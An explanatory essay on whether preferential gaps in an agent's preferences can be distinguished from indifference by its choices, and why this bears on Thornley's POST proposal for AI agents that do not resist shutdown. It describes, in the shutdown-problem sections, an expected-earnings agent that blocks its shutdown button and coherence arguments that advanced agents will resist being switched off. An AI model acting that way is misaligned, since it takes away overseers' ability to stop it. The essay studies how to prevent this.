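# Can preferential gaps be told apart from indifference?

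## Indifference, preferential gaps and the argument that depends on them

An agent that strictly prefers neither of two options may be indifferent, meaning it ranks them equally, or it may have a preferential gap, meaning it has no ranking of them. Most textbook models in decision theory leave out preferential gaps by assuming that an agent can rank any pair of options. Economists and philosophers have argued for decades that people do have such gaps, for instance between very different careers, and that having them can be reasonable.

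The philosopher Elliott Thornley brought the distinction into AI safety. He argues that an AI agent with preferential gaps can avoid exploitation without maximising expected utility, and that the right kind of gaps could keep it from resisting shutdown. Critics answer that an agent with a gap between two options and an agent indifferent between them would both pick one arbitrarily. If they are right, the gap makes no practical difference and Thornley's proposal fails.

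### Four attitudes to a pair of options

The usual definitions start from weak preference. An agent weakly prefers A to B if it ranks A at least as high as B. The other preference relations between A and B depend on whether weak preference holds in one direction, both or neither.

| Weakly prefers A to B? | Weakly prefers B to A? | Attitude | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | strict preference for A | A ≻ B |
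| no | yes | strict preference for B | B ≻ A |
| yes | yes | indifference | A ~ B |
| no | no | preferential gap | A ∥ B |

Completeness means that the agent has no preferential gaps. "Lack of preference" covers any case where the agent strictly prefers neither option, whether it is indifferent or has a gap.

Thornley illustrates indifference with two pots, each holding ten dollar bills. The agent does not care which it gets, and an eleventh bill in either pot would make it prefer that pot. Thornley's example of a preferential gap is a choice between a Fabergé egg and the agent's long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg might well leave the agent still undecided. The literature calls an improved option, such as the egg plus a dollar, a sweetening. A+ is a sweetening of A if the agent strictly prefers A+ to A, and A- is a souring of A if the agent strictly prefers A to A-.

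Definitions based on behaviour are useful for artificial agents. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) counts an agent as preferring X to Y if and only if it would deterministically choose X when offered the two, and as lacking a preference if and only if it would choose stochastically between them. These definitions don't separate indifference from a preferential gap. *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley 2024) notes that weak preference is hard to define through dispositions to choose, so it defines indifference and gaps without it. An agent that lacks a preference between two options is indifferent if every sweetening and souring would produce a strict preference, and has a gap if at least one would not. These definitions agree with the ones based on weak preference if weak preference is transitive and the supply of options is rich enough.

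### The coherence argument

Since about 2007, writers on AI safety have used what they call coherence arguments to predict how advanced AI will behave. Thornley sets the argument out in three steps:

1. There are theorems showing that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless one can represent it as maximising expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
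3. So one will be able to represent sufficiently advanced artificial agents as maximising expected utility.

A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. An agent maximises expected utility if it acts as if it had given every outcome a number, weighted each number by the outcome's probability and chosen the option with the highest total. Authors who accept the conclusion often also expect agents to gather resources and resist attempts to switch them off.

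The conclusion requires completeness because, of any two real numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. An agent whose attitudes match a scale of numbers therefore cannot have a preferential gap. The agent has no strict preference between the egg and the album, so on such a scale the two must get the same number. It also has no strict preference between the album and the egg with a dollar added, so those two must get the same number. But it strictly prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone, so the egg with the dollar must get a higher number. No assignment of numbers can meet all three requirements.

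The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the best-known result in the area, explicitly requires Completeness. An agent can be represented as an expected-utility maximiser if and only if its preferences satisfy Completeness, Transitivity, Independence and Continuity. The theorem does not concern exploitation or dominated strategies. The complete class theorem, which is also often cited, does concern them, but it assumes Completeness and Transitivity. Thornley concludes that no theorem establishes the first step, and that its defenders need a separate argument that preferential gaps are bad for an agent.

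The argument is a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with something it ranks below what it could have had. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends the axioms of expected utility theory largely with money pumps. Completeness is especially important to this defence because the money pumps for the other three axioms assume it.

### The money pump for Completeness

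The simplest version goes back to the philosopher Ruth Chang. Let A be the egg, B the album and A- the egg with a dollar taken from its owner. The agent has these attitudes:

A ≻ A-, A ∥ B, B ∥ A-

The agent starts with the egg and knows that two offers are coming. A trader first offers the album for the egg. The agent does not strictly prefer the egg, so it may accept. The trader then offers to return the egg for the album and a dollar. The agent does not strictly prefer the album to the egg less a dollar, so it may accept again. If it accepts both offers, it ends up with the egg less a dollar (A-), though it could have kept the egg and the dollar (A) by refusing both.

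This pump works only on an agent with a preferential gap. An agent that was indifferent between the egg and the album, and preferred the egg to the egg less a dollar, would also prefer the album to the egg less a dollar, so it would refuse the second trade.

But the agent's preferences allow the choices that lead to this loss without ever requiring them. The agent can refuse the first swap, or keep the album at the second, without going against any of its preferences. The risk is still real, since an agent that tossed a fair coin at each step would end up with A- one time in four. Gustafsson calls such a pump non-forcing and concedes that it is a poor scheme for an exploiter, who may end up having only swapped an album for an egg.

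Thornley's policy removes the remaining risk. The agent never chooses an option if it has already turned down one it strictly prefers. An agent that has given up the egg for the album will refuse the egg minus a dollar, because it strictly prefers the egg it gave up.

The policy would be of little interest unless an agent could follow it without acting against its own preferences. Thornley proves that it always can, on three assumptions: the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades it will face, and it can use backward induction, meaning that it can predict its later choices and take them into account now. Suppose an agent can either accept X or go on to a choice between Y and Z, and it goes on. Since it foresaw the later choice, Y and Z cannot both be strictly worse than X, or it would have taken X. Now suppose the policy rules out Y because X ≻ Y, leaving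 only Z. Choosing Z would go against the agent's preferences only if Y ≻ Z. But then X ≻ Z by transitivity, so Y and Z would both be strictly worse than X, which was ruled out above. The same reasoning extends to longer series of choices.

The assumptions about foresight are fair in this setting. If an agent loses money because it didn't know the second offer was coming, or couldn't think ahead, the loss isn't evidence against its preferences.

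Gustafsson replies with a stronger pump. Roughly, the agent again starts with the egg, and the trader makes up to four offers, moving to the next only if the agent declines. The agent can pay one dollar and keep the egg, then pay two dollars and keep the egg, then swap the egg for the album, and finally swap the egg for the album less a dollar. If it declines all four, it keeps the egg for free. Suppose the agent avoids any step that might leave it with something worse than a sure alternative and cannot leave it with anything better. We can work backwards from the fourth offer, which the agent might accept. Refusing the third offer therefore risks ending with the album less a dollar, and cannot lead to anything better than the album, so the agent would take the album. At the second offer it has a gap between the album and the egg less two dollars, so it might choose either. Refusing the first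 offer therefore risks a loss of two dollars, with no prospect of anything the agent strictly prefers to the egg less one dollar. So the agent accepts the first offer and pays a dollar to keep an egg it already owned.

This version does force the loss, but only given a principle Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability. It says that which choices are rational at a given point depends only on the outcomes the agent can still reach, not on options it turned down earlier. Thornley's policy explicitly violates this principle, which stops the pump from working. An agent that has refused to pay one dollar will not pay two, and an agent that has refused the album will not take the album less a dollar. Refusing the first offer can then lead only to the egg or the album. The egg is better than the egg less a dollar and the album is no worse, so the same cautious reasoning now favours refusing.

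Philosophers have long disputed whether it is rational to let past options bind present choices, a practice they call resolute choice. Thornley avoids the dispute, since what matters to someone designing an artificial agent is whether the agent can make a plan and stick to it, and plainly it can. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) gives a formal treatment in which agents with preferential gaps are immune to every forcing money pump, including under uncertainty.

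This seems enough to block the inference from "will not be exploited" to "has complete preferences". It does not show that a capable agent will keep its gaps. As Thornley acknowledges, an agent could protect itself just as well by filling them in, and how to ensure that it adopts the policy instead is an open problem. (Some critics also suspect that an agent following the policy would come to look complete over time.)

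### What hangs on the difference

Thornley is interested in preferential gaps because of the shutdown problem, the problem of designing a useful agent that will not interfere when people want to turn it off. The agent's preferences here are between trajectories, which are its possible "lives" from start to shutdown.

An agent built to earn money might strictly prefer a long trajectory in which it earns $2 to an equally long one in which it earns $1. Thornley shows that if the agent's preferences are complete, it can lack a preference between a given short trajectory and at most one of these long ones. If it is indifferent between the short trajectory and the $1 trajectory, it must strictly prefer the $2 trajectory to the short one. If it is indifferent between the short trajectory and the $2 trajectory, it must strictly prefer the short one to the $1 trajectory. The same limit of one applies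 if we add long trajectories worth $3, $4 and so on. For all the others, the agent cares how long it runs, and so may have a reason to delay or hasten its shutdown. The agent can be indifferent about shutdown, but only on what Thornley calls a knife edge, because any small improvement to the long trajectory would make the agent strictly prefer it.

*The Shutdown Problem* gives a numerical example of an agent's incentive to block its shutdown button. If the agent leaves the button alone, it earns $1 immediately, then has a 90% chance of being shut down before it can earn more and a 10% chance of earning another $2. If it blocks the button, it forgoes the first $1 but has a 90% chance of earning $2 and a 10% chance of being shut down before it earns anything. Its expected earnings are $1.20 if it leaves the button alone and $1.80 if it blocks it, so an agent that maximises expected earnings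 will block the button.

Thornley's remedy is to train agents to satisfy a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). Under POST, as defined in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024), an agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of equal length, which let it do useful work, but none between trajectories of different lengths. The aim is an agent that neither resists shutdown nor seeks it. A rival proposal would build "shutdown-seeking" agents, whose goal is to be turned off.

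POST cannot hold without preferential gaps. Let *s* be a short trajectory and *l*₁ and *l*₂ two long ones, with *l*₂ ≻ *l*₁. POST requires that the agent have no preference between *s* and either long trajectory. If it were indifferent in both cases, it would also be indifferent between *l*₁ and *l*₂, since indifference is transitive, and this contradicts its preference for *l*₂. The gaps must also be very wide. A person torn between two careers would stop being torn if one of them came with an extra billion dollars, but no improvement, however large, can give a POST agent a preference between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley sees no reason to think that gaps have a maximum size.

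For POST to produce good behaviour at the button, the agent must meet one more condition, which Thornley expects of any competent agent. If it lacks a preference between several outcomes, it will not give anything up to make some of them more likely than others. Someone who has no preference among the flavours on an ice cream shop's prize wheel, for example, will not bribe the owner to bias the spin. An agent that meets both conditions compares leaving the button alone with blocking it separately for each trajectory length. If shutdown comes early, leaving the button alone earns $1 and blocking it earns nothing. If shutdown comes late, leaving it alone earns $3 in total and blocking it earns $2. Leaving the button alone earns more in both cases, so the agent does that. Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that ignoring the value of a longer run will make such agents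 perform much worse.

The ice cream customer would not pay the bribe whether they were indifferent between the flavours or had a preferential gap between them. But with a gap, the lack of preference can persist when one option gets slightly better, and Thornley's whole proposal depends on that. Gustafsson points out that the definitions alone establish little practical difference. If we take an agent that satisfies expected utility theory and relabel every case of indifference as a gap, then without some further condition on how gaps behave, the new agent is no more exploitable than the old one and is equivalent to it for practical purposes. If both attitudes lead to an arbitrary pick, what observable difference is there between them?

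## The objection from behaviour and the reply from small improvements

Critics on the forums where Thornley published the argument concluded that a preferential gap is a feature of how we describe an agent and makes no difference to what the agent does. An agent offered the egg or the album has to do something, and leaving with neither is also a choice. If the agent tosses a coin, an observer can't tell whether it ranks the two equally or has no ranking of them.

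One critic raised this objection using the example of an AI built from several parts, each with its own utility function. Economists sometimes describe such a group with a list of utilities, one per member, and treat the group as preferring X to Y only if X is better for some member and worse for none. This leaves many pairs unranked, but the AI as a whole still takes one option, the other, or neither, so the critic suspected that the unranked pairs were a flaw in the description.

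Thornley had anticipated and rejected the objection in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). According to the objection, an agent strictly prefers X if it reliably takes X over Y, strictly prefers Y if it reliably takes Y, and is indifferent if it takes each some of the time. These cases seem to cover every possibility, so Completeness appears to hold automatically. Thornley calls this a bad argument, because an agent that chooses arbitrarily may be indifferent or may have a preferential gap.

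Another critic said that the complete class theorem doesn't apply to a rock, which has no ordered preferences, but that nobody would take a rock as evidence against the theorem. The critic wanted an example of something powerful that steers the future, does not behave like an expected-utility maximiser and still avoids dominated strategies. Thornley answered that a rock is the wrong example, because we can represent it as indifferent between all options, which makes its preferences complete. This seems right, because a rock has no strict preferences. Nothing counts as a sweetening or souring for it, and a scale that gives every option the same number fits it perfectly. Evidence of a gap must therefore show that the agent strictly prefers some options to others.

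The critics are right that choices between a single pair of options can't distinguish a preferential gap from indifference. Repeating the choice doesn't help, because an agent that takes the egg 500 times and the album 500 times has shown only that it lacks a preference between them. Thornley and colleagues concede that the standard definitions of indifference and preferential gaps give no way to tell the two apart by behaviour. Their reply depends on a pattern of choices over at least three options.

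### What three choices can show

Let A again be the egg, B the album and A- the egg less a dollar. An observer offers the agent each pair in many separate trials. The table compares an agent that is indifferent between the egg and the album with one that has a preferential gap between them, wide enough to remain after the loss of a dollar.

| Options offered | Indifferent agent takes | Agent with a gap takes |
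|---|---|---|
| A or A- | always A | always A |
| A or B | sometimes each | sometimes each |
| A- or B | always B | sometimes each |

The two agents differ only in the last row. To get from the pattern on the right to a preferential gap, we need two rules about how strict preference and indifference combine:

- If X ≻ Y and Y ~ Z, then X ≻ Z.
- If X ~ Y and Y ≻ Z, then X ≻ Z.

Both rules follow if weak preference is transitive. If X ≻ Y and Y ~ Z, the agent weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, so it weakly prefers X to Z. If it also weakly preferred Z to X, then by transitivity it would weakly prefer Y to X, which contradicts X ≻ Y. So X ≻ Z. The proof for the other rule is similar.

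Now suppose that A ≻ A-, and that the agent has no strict preference between A and B or between A- and B.

1. If A ~ B, then B ~ A and A ≻ A- together give B ≻ A-. But the agent has no strict preference between A- and B, so it is not indifferent between A and B.
2. If A- ~ B, then A ≻ A- and A- ~ B together give A ≻ B. But the agent has no strict preference between A and B, so it is not indifferent between A- and B.
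3. The agent has neither a strict preference nor indifference in either pair, so A ∥ B and A- ∥ B.

If we assume only the weaker claim that indifference is transitive, we can show only that the agent cannot be indifferent in both pairs, since it would then be indifferent between A and A-. It might still be indifferent in one of them. For example, if A ~ B, A ≻ A- and A- ∥ B, indifference is transitive, but taking a dollar from the egg's owner does not produce a preference for the album.

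This matters a little for the argument that POST requires gaps, which Thornley and colleagues base on the transitivity of indifference alone. They treat transitivity as equivalent to indifference being sensitive to every sweetening and souring. The two are equivalent for an agent with complete preferences and transitive strict preferences, but the example above shows that they need not be equivalent when there are gaps. Still, one gap is enough to make preferences incomplete. If an agent strictly ranks a hundred long trajectories, it can be indifferent between a given short trajectory and at most one of them, which leaves at least ninety-nine gaps.

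The same test addresses the critic's suspicion that the description is flawed. Suppose an AI has two parts. The first values A at 3, A- at 2 and B at 1, while the second values A at 1, A- at 1 and B at 3. The AI takes A over A- because A is better for the first part and no worse for the second. The parts disagree about whether B is better than A or A-, so the AI picks arbitrarily between B and either one. The two sets of values predict these choices, but no single utility function does if the agent always takes the option with the higher number and picks arbitrarily only when the numbers are equal. For instance, adding the two values gives 4 for A, 3 for A- and 4 for B, so the AI would always take B over A-.

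The test can establish a gap with a few well-chosen options, but it can only make indifference more likely. If the agent still picks arbitrarily after the loss of a dollar, and we grant the transitivity rules, it has a gap. If it now always takes the album, it may have been indifferent, or it may have had a gap less than a dollar wide. The observer can try ten cents and then one cent, but can never try every possible change.

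We can also measure a gap by varying the money attached to the egg. An indifferent agent picks arbitrarily at only one price and has a strict preference at any other. An agent with a gap picks arbitrarily over a range of prices, which one of Thornley's defenders compared to the spread between a dealer's buying and selling prices. An agent that can't rank an apple against a banana may still trade its apple for a banana and $10,000. If it refuses at $9,999, we have found the edge of a range, not the exact value of the fruit.

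Another commenter thought that an agent with a preferential gap would still differ only very slightly from an expected-utility maximiser. Thornley accepted this for an agent with a single gap, but pointed out that an agent can have any number of gaps and still avoid dominated strategies. A POST agent would have a great many gaps.

### The small-improvement argument

The test predates the debate about AI. Philosophers call the reasoning behind it the small-improvement argument and have used it mainly to argue that a rational person can have incomplete preferences. Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, credits the argument to Ronald de Sousa in 1974. The idea of slightly improving one of two apparently equal options goes back to Leonard Savage's 1954 book on the foundations of statistics.

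De Sousa imagined a woman who seems indifferent between her virtue and $1,000. Everyone prefers $1,500 to $1,000, so if she were indifferent, she would prefer $1,500 to her virtue, but she still has no preference. De Sousa concluded that the money and the virtue were incomparable. Joseph Raz later called this kind of insensitivity "the mark of incommensurability". In Ruth Chang's example, neither a career in law nor one in philosophy is better than the other. Adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary improves the legal career, but apparently doesn't make it better than the philosophical one.

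Caspar Hare's "Take the Sugar" (2010) applies the same preferences to a choice between gambles. Suppose the first gamble pays A if a fair coin lands heads and B if it lands tails, while the second pays B+ on heads and A+ on tails. Someone indifferent between A and B would prefer the second gamble's prize however the coin landed. For someone with a wide enough gap, neither result gives a reason to prefer the second gamble, because B+ ∥ A and A+ ∥ B. Yet the second gamble offers even chances of A+ and B+, while the first offers even chances of A and B, which seems a clear reason to take the second. Hare favours taking it. An indifferent agent would not face this conflict, so an agent that sometimes turned down the second gamble would also give evidence of a gap.

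Raleigh objects that the small-improvement argument assumes transitivity and that its proponents have seldom defended this assumption. Take someone who prefers A+ to A, has no strict preference between A and B, and does not prefer A+ to B. If we assume the transitivity rules, this person cannot be indifferent between A and B, so their preferences are incomplete. But we could just as well assume Completeness. Then the person must be indifferent between A and B, and transitivity fails, because A+ ≻ A and A ~ B but not A+ ≻ B. We can't tell from the choices alone which assumption to give up.

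Some presentations of the argument seem to do without transitivity. Chang uses the principle that we may substitute equally good things for each other in any comparison, and Michael Messerli and Kevin Reuter argue that ordinary logic is enough. Raleigh replies that the substitution principle entails the transitivity rule. Logic would let us substitute A for B if they were the same thing, but ranking them equally doesn't make them the same thing. We also can't assume that people follow the transitivity rule, since Messerli and Reuter's own experiments suggest that a significant majority would violate it in hard cases like Chang's.

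Money-pump arguments for transitivity don't settle the matter either, because they assume Completeness. Raleigh has a weak intuition that transitivity is more central to rational choice, but thinks the small-improvement argument doesn't support that intuition.

This is a good objection to using small improvements to prove that a rational person can have incomplete preferences, but a much weaker one to Thornley's use of them. Thornley and colleagues state in an appendix that "we suppose that indifference is transitive and that preferential gaps are not transitive". Someone who rejects this assumption can describe the agent as indifferent between A and B, and between A- and B, while strictly preferring A to A-. But no scale of numbers fits that description either, so the agent still can't be represented as maximising expected utility. Thornley's policy still protects the agent from exploitation,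 since the proof assumes transitivity only for strict preference. The agent also still lacks a preference after a small change to one option, which is what the shutdown proposal requires.

What we call the pattern therefore depends on the dispute over transitivity. The critics originally claimed that there was no difference to observe, and they seem to be wrong about that, at least if the choices reflect stable preferences. Critics could instead deny that a fully rational agent would have these preferences. Donald Regan argues that such a person should conclude only that they are unsure how the options compare.

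### Has a trained agent shown the pattern?

Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents to collect coins in small grids. Each grid has a button that delays shutdown, so the agent can choose between a short run and a long one. The reward for a coin shrinks each time the agent repeats a run length within the same series of runs, so the agent gets more reward by varying the length. But it can't tell one run in a series from another, so it can't alternate and does best by choosing at random. In the main grid, agents trained this way pressed the button about half the time, while agents trained with an ordinary reward pressed it almost always.

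Two of the other grids together produce the pattern in the table. Let A be a long run that collects a coin worth 2, A- a long run that collects a coin worth 1, and B a short run that collects a coin worth 1. In one grid, agents consistently chose A over A- and chose stochastically between A and B. In the other, they chose stochastically between A- and B.

This evidence is limited because the researchers trained a separate agent for each grid, so no single agent made all three choices. Each agent could have been indifferent between the long and short runs it faced, and combining their choices doesn't give any of them a gap. Thornley and colleagues plan a much better test, in which they will train one agent on several grids, and they expect that agent to show the whole pattern.

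### Choosing from menus

Economists have a related method that uses menus of more than two options. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, challenge the common belief in economics that the preferences people reveal by choosing must be complete. They call a preferential gap "indecisiveness". The belief is based on a consistency condition called the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP). WARP requires that if an agent finds X acceptable on a menu that includes Y, the agent also finds X acceptable on any other menu that includes both options and on which Y is acceptable.

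Suppose an agent would accept either option from the menu {A, B}, and we then add A+, the egg with an extra dollar. If the agent is indifferent between A and B and has transitive preferences, it prefers A+ to both, so it would accept only A+. If it instead has a wide enough gap between A and B, it would accept A+ or B but not A, because A+ is better than A but not better than B. This violates WARP, which requires A to be acceptable on the larger menu because A and B were both acceptable on the smaller one and B still is.

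Eliaz and Ok replace WARP with a weaker condition and use it to build a theory of choice with and without risk. In their theory, an agent can be indifferent between some options and indecisive about others, and an observer can tell which from the agent's choices. They suggest that the theory may also help explain preference reversals, in which people choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they turned down.

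Using menus doesn't overcome Raleigh's objection. An agent with complete but intransitive preferences, indifferent between B and each version of the egg, would also accept A+ or B and reject A when all three are available. This agent isn't indifferent between A and B if indifference means treating two options as interchangeable on every menu, though it can still count as indifferent on a looser definition. Under either definition, an observer can detect that the agent treats A and B differently once A+ is available.

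But the observer needs to know every option the agent would accept, which economists call a choice correspondence. *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016) makes clear that this is what the theory has to explain. A single pick isn't enough, because if the agent takes B from {A, A+, B}, we know that B was acceptable but not whether A was too.

With an artificial agent, the observer could offer the same menu many times and see which options the agent ever picks. This works if the agent picks each acceptable option some of the time. An agent that always picks the first acceptable option on the list would appear to have strict preferences, so the observer should at least shuffle the order. The trials must also be separate, because an agent that follows Thornley's policy and remembers turning down the egg will refuse the egg less a dollar, even if it would sometimes have taken the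 reduced offer in a fresh choice against the album.

Suppose the agent would pick A a third of the time if A were acceptable. The chance that it would never pick an acceptable A in twenty independent trials is (2/3)²⁰, or about 1 in 3,300, so if it never picks A, the observer can be fairly confident that it rejects A. A single pick is harder to interpret, because the agent might find A acceptable but seldom pick it, or it might have made a mistake.

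## Whether noise or uncertainty could produce the same choices

These tests assume that the agent ranks the options the same way each time it chooses. If its ranking shifts between choices, or if it can't tell exactly what an option is worth to it, it might take the egg on some trials and the album on others without having a preferential gap.

A critic on one of the forums said that people find it very hard to predict how much they would value the egg or the album, so an extra dollar falls within the margin of error. Sums of money are different, because anyone can see that $1,000,001 is more than $1,000,000. The critic thought that if someone had perfect information and still had no preference between the egg and the album, an extra dollar would decide the choice.

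Thornley replied that this is a strong claim, since it implies that no agent with perfect information has a gap between any two options. Someone might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, and still prefer mint with chips to plain mint. A person can know all three flavours well, so ignorance is a less natural explanation. Thornley added that gaps are hard to deny if preference is defined by behaviour.

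Uncertainty alone doesn't explain the egg case either, at least for an agent that maximises expected utility. Suppose the agent thinks the egg is equally likely to be worth $0 or $200 to it, knows that the album is worth $100, and cares only about the average. The two options tie, but adding a dollar to the egg raises its average to $101, so the agent takes the egg. The same is true however uncertain the agent is about the egg's value. The critic must therefore also assume that the agent can't detect small differences in value, or that its estimates change from one choice to the next.

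### Differences too small to notice

In 1956, R. Duncan Luce studied agents that can't detect small differences, using orderings now known as semiorders. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, describe a version in which the agent has a utility for every option but strictly prefers X to Y only if X's utility exceeds Y's by more than some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10 and the utilities are 100 for A, 106 for B and 112 for A+. The agent strictly prefers A+ to A, because they differ by 12, but has no strict preference between B and either of them. It shows the same pattern as an agent with a preferential gap, although all its choices come from a single utility scale.

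If we call every unnoticeable difference indifference, indifference isn't transitive. Ok and Tserenjigmid instead call two options indifferent only if they are so close that comparing each with a third option never separates them. On their definition, this agent has a gap between A and B. Raleigh pointed out the same choice of description.

But a single threshold can explain only narrow gaps. If the agent notices the difference between A and A+, and again between A+ and a further improvement A++, then A and A++ differ by more than twice the threshold, so B can't be within one threshold of both. An observer can test for this by offering the album against the egg, the egg plus a dollar and the egg plus two dollars. If the agent always takes an extra dollar when the options are otherwise the same, but picks arbitrarily in all three comparisons with the album, no single threshold fits its choices.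 The same choices would result, though, if people are precise about money and vague about eggs and albums, as the critic supposes.

### An agent whose tastes vary

The critic can do better by supposing that the agent's estimates change. Suppose each option (*x*, *y*) has a score *x* for market value and a score *y* for sentimental value. At each choice, the agent draws a weight *w* uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and values each option at *wx* + (1 − *w*)*y*. Let A = (10, 0), A+ = (11, 0) and B = (0, 10).

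- Between A+ and A, the agent compares 11*w* with 10*w*, so it always takes A+.
- Between A and B, it takes A if 10*w* > 10(1 − *w*), which means *w* > 1/2. This happens half the time.
- Between A+ and B, it takes A+ if 11*w* > 10(1 − *w*), which means *w* > 10/21. The probability is 11/21, or about 52%.

On the behavioural definition, this agent prefers A+ to A and lacks a preference between B and either of them. It therefore has a preferential gap by the sweetening test, even though it has a complete ranking at every draw. Offering all three options together doesn't distinguish it from an agent without a complete ranking, because both would choose A+ or B and never A.

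An agent that tossed a fair coin whenever it had a gap would take A+ over B 50% of the time, while an agent with varying tastes would do so 52% of the time. An observer would need about 3,500 trials to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the observer improved A to (20, 0), the agent with varying tastes would take it two times in three, and about 70 trials would be enough. But an agent with a gap need not toss a fair coin, so a shift in the frequencies is only weak evidence against a gap.

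Adding a compromise option makes the test sharper. Let C = (4, 4), which is worth 4 at every draw. The agent chooses C over A when *w* is below 0.4 and C over B when *w* is above 0.6, so it chooses C 40% of the time in each pairing. But when all three options are available, it never chooses C, because A or B is always worth at least 5. Thornley and colleagues expect advanced agents to satisfy Maximality, which means ruling out any option if they strictly prefer another available one and choosing stochastically among the rest. An agent that satisfies Maximality and has preferential gaps between all three options would sometimes choose C.

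A series of trades can also distinguish the two kinds of agent. Suppose the agent with varying tastes starts with A and can't foresee later offers. It trades A for B with probability 1/2. If a trader then offers A- = (9, 0) for B, it accepts when *w* > 10/19, which has probability 9/19. It therefore ends up with A- with probability 9/38, or about 24%, although it ranks A above A- at every draw. Foresight lowers this probability only slightly. If the agent knows it will draw a new weight before the second offer, but judges the possible results by its current weight, it accepts the first trade when *w* < 100/209 and ends up with A- about 23% of the time.

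An agent that follows Thornley's policy never makes this pair of trades. The difference comes from the policy, since an agent with a preferential gap would end up with A- 25% of the time if it tossed a coin at each step. The agent with varying tastes could adopt the policy too. Its example still counts against the view that a complete ranking protects an agent from exploitation, because it has a complete ranking whenever it chooses and still loses. To avoid the loss, it needs a ranking that stays the same or a rule that takes account of what it has given up.

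### Experiments with people

Economists have the same problem with human subjects, who often choose differently when they face the same options twice. Ok and Tserenjigmid consider three possible reasons: the person is indifferent, has a preferential gap, or has a favourite but occasionally tries something else. They leave aside changing tastes, mistakes and limited attention.

One of their examples matches the sweetening pattern, and they think a gap explains it much better than indifference does. But their tests are based only on whether a person ever chooses an option, not how often. Someone who takes X over Y 99% of the time can pass the test for indifference, though a strict preference with occasional mistakes seems more plausible. They therefore treat the tests as necessary conditions, which can rule out an explanation but can't establish one. They also show that some models in which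 utility varies at random produce choices that fit a fixed but incomplete ranking, so a researcher who sees only those choices can't tell which of the two produced them.

Another approach is to let people report that they can't rank the options. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, asked more than 1,300 people online to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $2 if it was a verb and $14 if it wasn't. Subjects could say that they preferred one gamble, that they were indifferent, or that they didn't know. The researchers used these rankings to estimate each subject's preferences, predicted from the estimate what the subject would choose in a question they never saw, and paid them according to that predicted choice. This gave subjects a reason to leave out any ranking they didn't trust.

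In the main sample, 39% of participants said at least once that they couldn't rank two gambles, but they did so in only about 3% of comparisons. They tended to do so when the gambles were far apart, which doesn't look like a failure to notice small differences.

Nielsen and Rigotti also tested whether uncertainty about the odds was responsible. Among subjects who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43% reported at least one pair they couldn't rank, compared with 36% of those who were sure. When other subjects were told the exact probability, the share reporting such a pair stayed the same. This counts against uncertainty about the odds as the main cause, but it doesn't rule out the forum critic's explanation, because subjects might still have been unsure how much they disliked risk, which Nielsen and Rigotti call imprecise taste. Economists model imprecise taste, like the AI built from several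 parts, with a set of utility functions that must all agree. If we treat each weight from 0 to 1 in the earlier example as one such function, we get a gap between A and B. The agent with varying tastes uses the same set but lets one function decide at a time.

The results also contain a lot of apparent noise. When subjects had to choose, 95% reversed at least one strict preference that they had reported when they were free not to choose. Nielsen and Rigotti interpret these reversals as signs of unreported gaps, and point out that reversals were most common on the questions that other subjects most often said they couldn't answer. But people would also make more errors on hard questions, so noise would explain this pattern about as well. Nielsen and Rigotti accept that errors or varying preferences could account for some of the reversals.

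In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let people select more than one option. Each subject saw 50 menus of two, three or four options drawn from six pairs of £10 gift cards. One group had to select at least one option from every menu, while the other could postpone by answering "I'm not choosing now". The analysis covers 273 of the 282 people recruited at the University of St Andrews, leaving out nine who always selected everything or always postponed.

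At the end, each subject received a gift-card pair from one menu chosen at random, along with up to £2.40 in cash. They got £2.40 if they kept an earlier selection, £2.10 if they had postponed the choice, and £1.20 if they switched to something they hadn't selected. If they had selected everything, a random draw decided which pair they got. Someone indifferent between all the options therefore lost nothing by selecting them all, and someone with a clear favourite had no reason to postpone.

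Letting people postpone a choice gives indifference and gaps different effects on behaviour. In one of Gerasimou's models, a person selects only options that are at least as good as everything else on the menu, and postpones if there are none. Someone indifferent between two options selects both or neither, while someone with a gap between them never selects either when both are available. Gerasimou considers this distinction more robust than Eliaz and Ok's, because any choices that fit their model with some indifference also fit a version in which gaps replace all the indifference.

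In the latest figures (Gerasimou 2026), about 55% of subjects fit one of three models well. Ordinary utility maximisation fits 33% best, and models with incomplete preferences fit the other 22% best. In the earlier analysis, Gerasimou found that nearly two thirds of the subjects with incomplete preferences showed both indifference and gaps. But each subject saw each menu only once, so the experiment couldn't measure how much their choices would vary if they saw the same menu again.

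An earlier experiment in which subjects could also pay to postpone gives some evidence against noise. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) found that most subjects who postponed departed from utility maximisation mainly by postponing, and were fairly consistent when they did choose. The agent with varying tastes, by contrast, has a favourite at every draw, so it has no reason to pay to postpone unless it looks ahead, and its choices would often conflict.

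### Do trained agents have gaps, or just a habit of randomising?

With artificial agents we know where the randomness comes from, because researchers train it in. Thornley and colleagues call the shrinking reward they gave their coin-collecting agents Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). In run number *i* of a series, the reward for a coin of value *c* is:

λ^(*N* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

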